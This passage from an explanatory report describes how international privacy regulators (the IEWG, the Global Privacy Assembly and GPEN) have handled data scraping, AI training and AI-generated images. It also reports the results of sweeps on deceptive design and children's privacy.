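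The claim about impact is plausible for joint statements, since a company may find it harder to ignore a dozen regulators than one. The claim is harder to assess for investigations, because the IEWG's 2025 report lists sessions, workshops and publications but does not identify any joint investigation that resulted from them.

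## What has each done about data scraping and AI?

Most of the published work on data scraping and AI comes from the GPA and its members. IEWG members issued two joint statements on scraping, the group coordinated another on AI-generated images, and the GPA has adopted several resolutions on AI. In the same years, GPEN ran sweeps on manipulative design and children's privacy.

| Date | Action | Who acted | Number taking part |
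|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First joint statement on scraping | Members of the IEWG | 12 |
| January to February 2024 | Sweep on deceptive design | GPEN members | 26 |
| October 2024 | Concluding joint statement on scraping | Members of the IEWG | 16 |
| September 2025 | Resolutions on AI training data, human oversight and digital education | GPA | Whole assembly |
| November 2025 | Sweep on children's privacy | GPEN members | 27 |
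| February 2026 | Joint statement on AI-generated images | Signatories that the IEWG brought together | 61 |
| November 2026 | Resolutions on AI in education, agentic AI and other subjects | GPA | Whole assembly |

### The 2023 statement on scraping

The scraping work began in May 2021, when Hong Kong's privacy commissioner chaired an IEWG session on an incident in which scrapers had taken data from Facebook. In June, Australia's authority led a closed session on scraping in general. Participants compared their national laws and past cases and considered whether to intervene together, according to the Global Privacy Assembly. Several wanted to, so Australia's authority set up a sub-group. The Australian and Canadian offices circulated a final draft in July 2023.

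Twelve authorities, including Canada's, published the *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) on 24 August. Their main point was that in most countries privacy law still protects personal information that anyone can see online, and scrapers have to comply with it. Platforms also have to protect their users' information from unlawful scraping, and in many jurisdictions they may have to report mass scraping as a data breach.

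The signatories worried that criminals could use scraped contact details for phishing or identity fraud, and that scraped photographs could end up in facial recognition databases. Deleting a post does little once someone has copied it. The signatories did not mention training AI models, although ChatGPT had been public for almost nine months.

Since no single safeguard is enough, they asked platforms to combine several, in proportion to how sensitive the information is. A platform might:

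- make a team responsible for dealing with scraping
- limit how many profiles one account can visit per hour or day
- watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast
- detect bots, for example with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software), and block their IP addresses
- send scrapers cease-and-desist letters and make them confirm that they have deleted the data
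- notify users and regulators where the law treats scraping as a breach.

The signatories phrased these recommendations as what platforms "should" do, and the statement creates no new duties. But they warned that many of the recommendations are explicit legal requirements in some countries, or that courts and regulators may interpret the law as requiring them. A company that ignores the recommendations could therefore be breaking existing laws.

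The signatories sent the text to Alphabet (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok), Meta (Facebook, Instagram and Threads), Microsoft (LinkedIn), Sina (Weibo) and X. They invited each company to explain within a month how it complied, and said they might publish the answers.

This approach places more responsibility on the companies being scraped than on the scrapers. Canada's office headlined its 2023 news release *Social media companies should take steps to prevent unlawful data scraping*, and the statement does not list measures for scrapers. The signatories' reason was that platforms have their own legal duties towards the data they host. Another reason, which the signatories did not give, is practical. A large platform is easy to find and can obstruct many scrapers at once, while a scraper may be anonymous and outside an authority's reach.

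No US authority signed, although the FTC had helped to lead the IEWG two years earlier and belonged to its cybersecurity sub-group in 2023. The signatories did not explain its absence, so any explanation is conjecture. The absence matters because four of the six companies that received the statement have their headquarters in the United States. The other two are based in mainland China, so none of the twelve signatories was the home regulator of any of the companies, though each could apply its own law to what the companies did in its territory.

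### The talks and the 2024 statement

Over the following months, the signatories communicated with several of the six companies in writing and online, but they have not said which ones. The Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance, an industry group, also approached the signatories, as did a commercial scraping company that wanted to explain how it tried to collect public data lawfully.

The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), which Canada's office also published, describes what the signatories had learned. By then Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain had joined the original twelve. The companies generally confirmed that they already used many of the recommended measures. Some also made scraping harder through design, such as random account addresses and page elements that change unpredictably. The companies said they use AI to catch scrapers,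 who now use AI themselves to imitate real users. The authorities concluded that no safeguard is certain to work, because a sophisticated scraper that takes only a little data can look like an ordinary user, but they thought a changing combination of measures could work well against mass scraping.

These findings rest largely on what the companies told the authorities, who did not describe any tests of the safeguards or give figures for how much scraping the safeguards prevent.

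The most detailed new material is about scraping that platforms allow. Several companies said they let third parties collect data in bulk, usually under terms that require the third party to obey the law. They admitted that it can be hard to tell whether the data is used only as agreed. The authorities replied that a contract alone cannot make scraping lawful. The platform must also have a lawful basis for giving access, be open about what it allows, and obtain consent where the law requires it.

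A contract also needs to do more than tell the third party to follow the law. The authorities suggested that it limit which information the third party may take and for what purposes, and set out the consequences of a breach. The platform should then monitor compliance and enforce the terms. The authorities also saw advantages in giving access through an application programming interface (API), a controlled channel for software to request data, because a platform can require credentials and log what each user takes. The same rules apply to access for research. Some privacy laws have no exception for research in the public interest, and others may have only a narrow one.

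The authorities had asked the companies about their own scraping and their use of scraped data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They concluded that a company that trains AI on scraped data, or on data from its own platform, must comply with privacy law and any law specific to AI. They also asked companies to follow the principles in a resolution on generative AI that the GPA had adopted in 2023. The conclusion about AI training closes a gap in the first statement, which would have let a platform present itself as a victim of scraping while using the same kind of data itself. But the authorities did not say when training on public posts is lawful, and they probably could not have given one answer under sixteen different sets of laws.

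Smaller companies have the same duty to protect data, though the authorities pointed them to cheaper tools and outside providers. The message to scrapers hardly changed between the two statements. The authorities wrote that neither was "primarily directed at data scrapers", but reminded commercial scrapers that they should comply with privacy law too.

The initiative ended without formal enforcement. The authorities thanked the companies for their openness, which they said let them set out expectations "without the need for formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". That argument is reasonable for small offices, and companies may well speak more freely in talks than under investigation. The authorities also warned that inadequate safeguards could still lead to enforcement, including joint enforcement.

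It is hard to tell whether the exercise changed what any platform does, because the companies said many of the measures were already in place. When the Global Privacy Assembly described the first statement's success in 2024, it cited media and industry attention, more signatures and a mention in an OECD report on AI and privacy, none of which shows how much scraping takes place.

### Closed sessions on TikTok, ChatGPT and others

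The IEWG has also discussed particular companies and products in private. In February 2023 it discussed the British authority's investigation of PimEyes, a facial recognition company. On 11 May that year it held a closed enforcement session on what authorities were doing about TikTok and ChatGPT. In May 2024 it discussed Hong Kong's investigation of Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and updates on other cases.

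The IEWG's annual reports give the dates and subjects of these sessions but not what members said or decided. When the Global Privacy Assembly listed the group's main achievements in 2025, it included the discussion of TikTok and ChatGPT but did not connect it to any joint statement or investigation. Some authorities may still have changed their own investigations as a result of the sessions.

### The 2026 statement on AI-generated images

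Sixty-one signatories issued the *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* on 23 February 2026. The IEWG coordinated the statement, and Canada's office published it on its website. The signatories were concerned about AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent.

The signatories said "recent developments" had prompted them to act, particularly image and video generators built into widely used social media platforms. Users could make intimate or defamatory pictures of real people with these tools. The signatories were especially worried about children, who might face bullying or exploitation. They did not name a company or product.

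They asked organisations that develop or use such systems to do four things:

- **Safeguards.** Prevent the misuse of personal information and the creation of intimate images without consent, particularly of children.
- **Openness.** Explain what the system can do, which uses are acceptable and what happens to people who misuse it.
- **Removal.** Give people an easy way to request the removal of harmful content, and respond quickly.
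- **Children.** Add stronger protections for children, and give clear information to them, their parents and their teachers.

The signatories noted that specific legal requirements vary, but that creating intimate images of someone without their consent can be a crime in many jurisdictions.

The statement has almost four times as many signatories as the concluding statement on scraping. The IEWG had a little over 35 members in mid-2025, so many of the signatories must have come from outside the group. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, South Korea and the European Data Protection Board all signed, though none of them had signed either scraping statement. Of the sixteen authorities that signed the concluding scraping statement, only the national authorities of Australia, Morocco and Spain did not sign this one. No US authority signed this time either.

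The text may have attracted more support because it is easier to agree to. It is much shorter than the scraping statements, recommends no particular technical measures and does not ask any named company to reply. The signatories said they aim to share information about how they are handling the problem, including through enforcement, as far as their laws allow, but they did not announce a joint investigation.

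### The GPA's resolutions on AI

The GPA adopted three resolutions at its annual meeting in Seoul in September 2025, according to *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025), a notice from the EDPS, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. The resolutions cover personal data used to develop AI models, "meaningful human oversight" of decisions involving AI, and digital education.

The resolution on AI development is the closest to the scraping work. It covers the collection, use and disclosure of personal data in pre-training (when a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data), further training, and fine-tuning (when developers adapt the model with a smaller set). The GPA adopted it on 19 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure*. The resolution came from the whole assembly, whereas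 the 2024 scraping statement had dealt with AI training only briefly and on behalf of sixteen authorities.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) treats the GPA's annual conference as a good guide to regulators' priorities. Linkomies, in *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI*, thinks the GPA's resolutions carry much weight, but that its membership of some 140 authorities limits how far it can agree on controversial matters. Both points seem right. A developer can learn from a resolution what regulators are likely to ask about, but national authorities and courts will probably still have to settle the hardest questions.

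In Brussels in November 2026, the GPA adopted resolutions on AI in education and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. It also adopted resolutions on privacy-enhancing technologies, money laundering and terrorist financing, and the exchange of best practice.

The education resolution has eleven principles, according to CNIL, which chairs the GPA working group on digital education. Schools and their suppliers should put the child's best interests first, strictly limit what they use the data for, and assess the risks to privacy. The principles also cover automated decisions and the contracts under which schools buy AI tools. The members made six commitments, none of which is to investigate anyone. These include raising awareness, promoting the resolution, sharing resources and stressing the need for a legal framework for AI in schools.

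### GPEN's sweeps

GPEN's most visible work, by contrast, is its sweeps, in which members examine actual websites and apps. One or more authorities coordinate each sweep and write a common set of instructions and questions. Each participant then chooses which websites or apps to examine, often in a sector it already prioritizes. In the same week, staff from all the participants, called sweepers, use these websites and apps as an ordinary person would. They might open an account, read the privacy policy, change the settings and try to delete the account. They record the results on a form, and the coordinators combine the answers into a report.

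Authorities can use a sweep's findings to decide whom to advise, contact or investigate, but a sweep is not itself an investigation, and its findings don't establish that anyone broke the law. The samples are not random, so the percentages describe only the services that authorities chose to examine.

GPEN's 2024 sweep examined deceptive design, or interfaces that push people into choices against their own interests. Canada's office coordinated it. Between 29 January and 2 February, 26 authorities carried out 1,010 reviews of websites and apps, though some reviews may have covered the same service. Another 27 authorities from the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) examined deceptive design as a consumer protection issue. It was the first sweep the two networks had coordinated. The FTC, which signed none of the three joint statements, took part in GPEN's review.

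The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) reports that sweepers found at least one deceptive pattern in 97% of the reviews. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common pattern was a long or confusing privacy policy, which 89% of the services had. Any policy of more than 3,000 words counted as too long, but a company can write a long policy without meaning to trick anyone, and legal requirements may make it longer.

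In 55% of cases, sweepers could not find a way to delete an account. About 29% of services used emotional language to dissuade people from deleting their accounts, and 9% demanded more personal information to close an account than to open it.

The latest sweep, on children's privacy, took place from 3 to 7 November 2025. The 27 participating authorities examined 876 websites and apps and repeated many of the questions from a sweep ten years earlier. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network reported these changes:

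| Finding | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Service used some form of age check | 15% | 45% |
| Accounts were easy to delete | 29% | 64% |
| Privacy policy said the service might share data with third parties | 51% | 85% |
| Service required a name for full use | 29% | 41% |

More services check ages now, but many of the checks are weak. Among services that set a minimum age and checked it, 88% let users simply state their age. Sweepers got round the checks in 72% of the cases where they reported whether they could. For 41% of the services, they would not have been comfortable with a child using the service, though this was a personal judgement.

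Australia's regulator, the OAIC, announced in *2025 global privacy sweep puts websites and apps used by children* that risks to children's privacy had increased over the decade. The sweep's coordinators called the results mixed and wrote that some risks "may have increased". Their more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because account deletion improved a great deal, the 2025 questions were more detailed, and the coordinators said the sweep was not a scientific study.

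### GPEN's own work on AI and scraping

Little of GPEN's work on AI or scraping appears to be public. The network held teleconferences on facial recognition in 2021, and its members may well discuss AI on their regular calls, which are private.

The 2025 sweep dealt with AI only marginally. Sweepers found that 19 services estimated users' ages. In every case where they recorded the method, the service used software to analyse the user's face. Sweepers also noted harmful material in algorithmic feeds, and praised tips telling users not to share personal information with a chatbot.

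GPEN can address companies publicly. In May 2021, it issued a joint news release with ICPEN about Google's decision to make app providers on its Play Store explain what data they collect. The two networks linked the decision to growing international pressure. A GPEN statement on AI would therefore have some precedent.

The sweep is poorly suited to examining scraping and AI training, because users cannot see either happening. The coordinators of the 2024 sweep noted that sweepers similarly could not detect manipulation built into a service's underlying systems, such as algorithms that steer people. A future sweep could check whether platforms tell users that their posts may train AI, and how easy it is to refuse. To find out which data a company actually used, an authority would need to demand records under its national powers.
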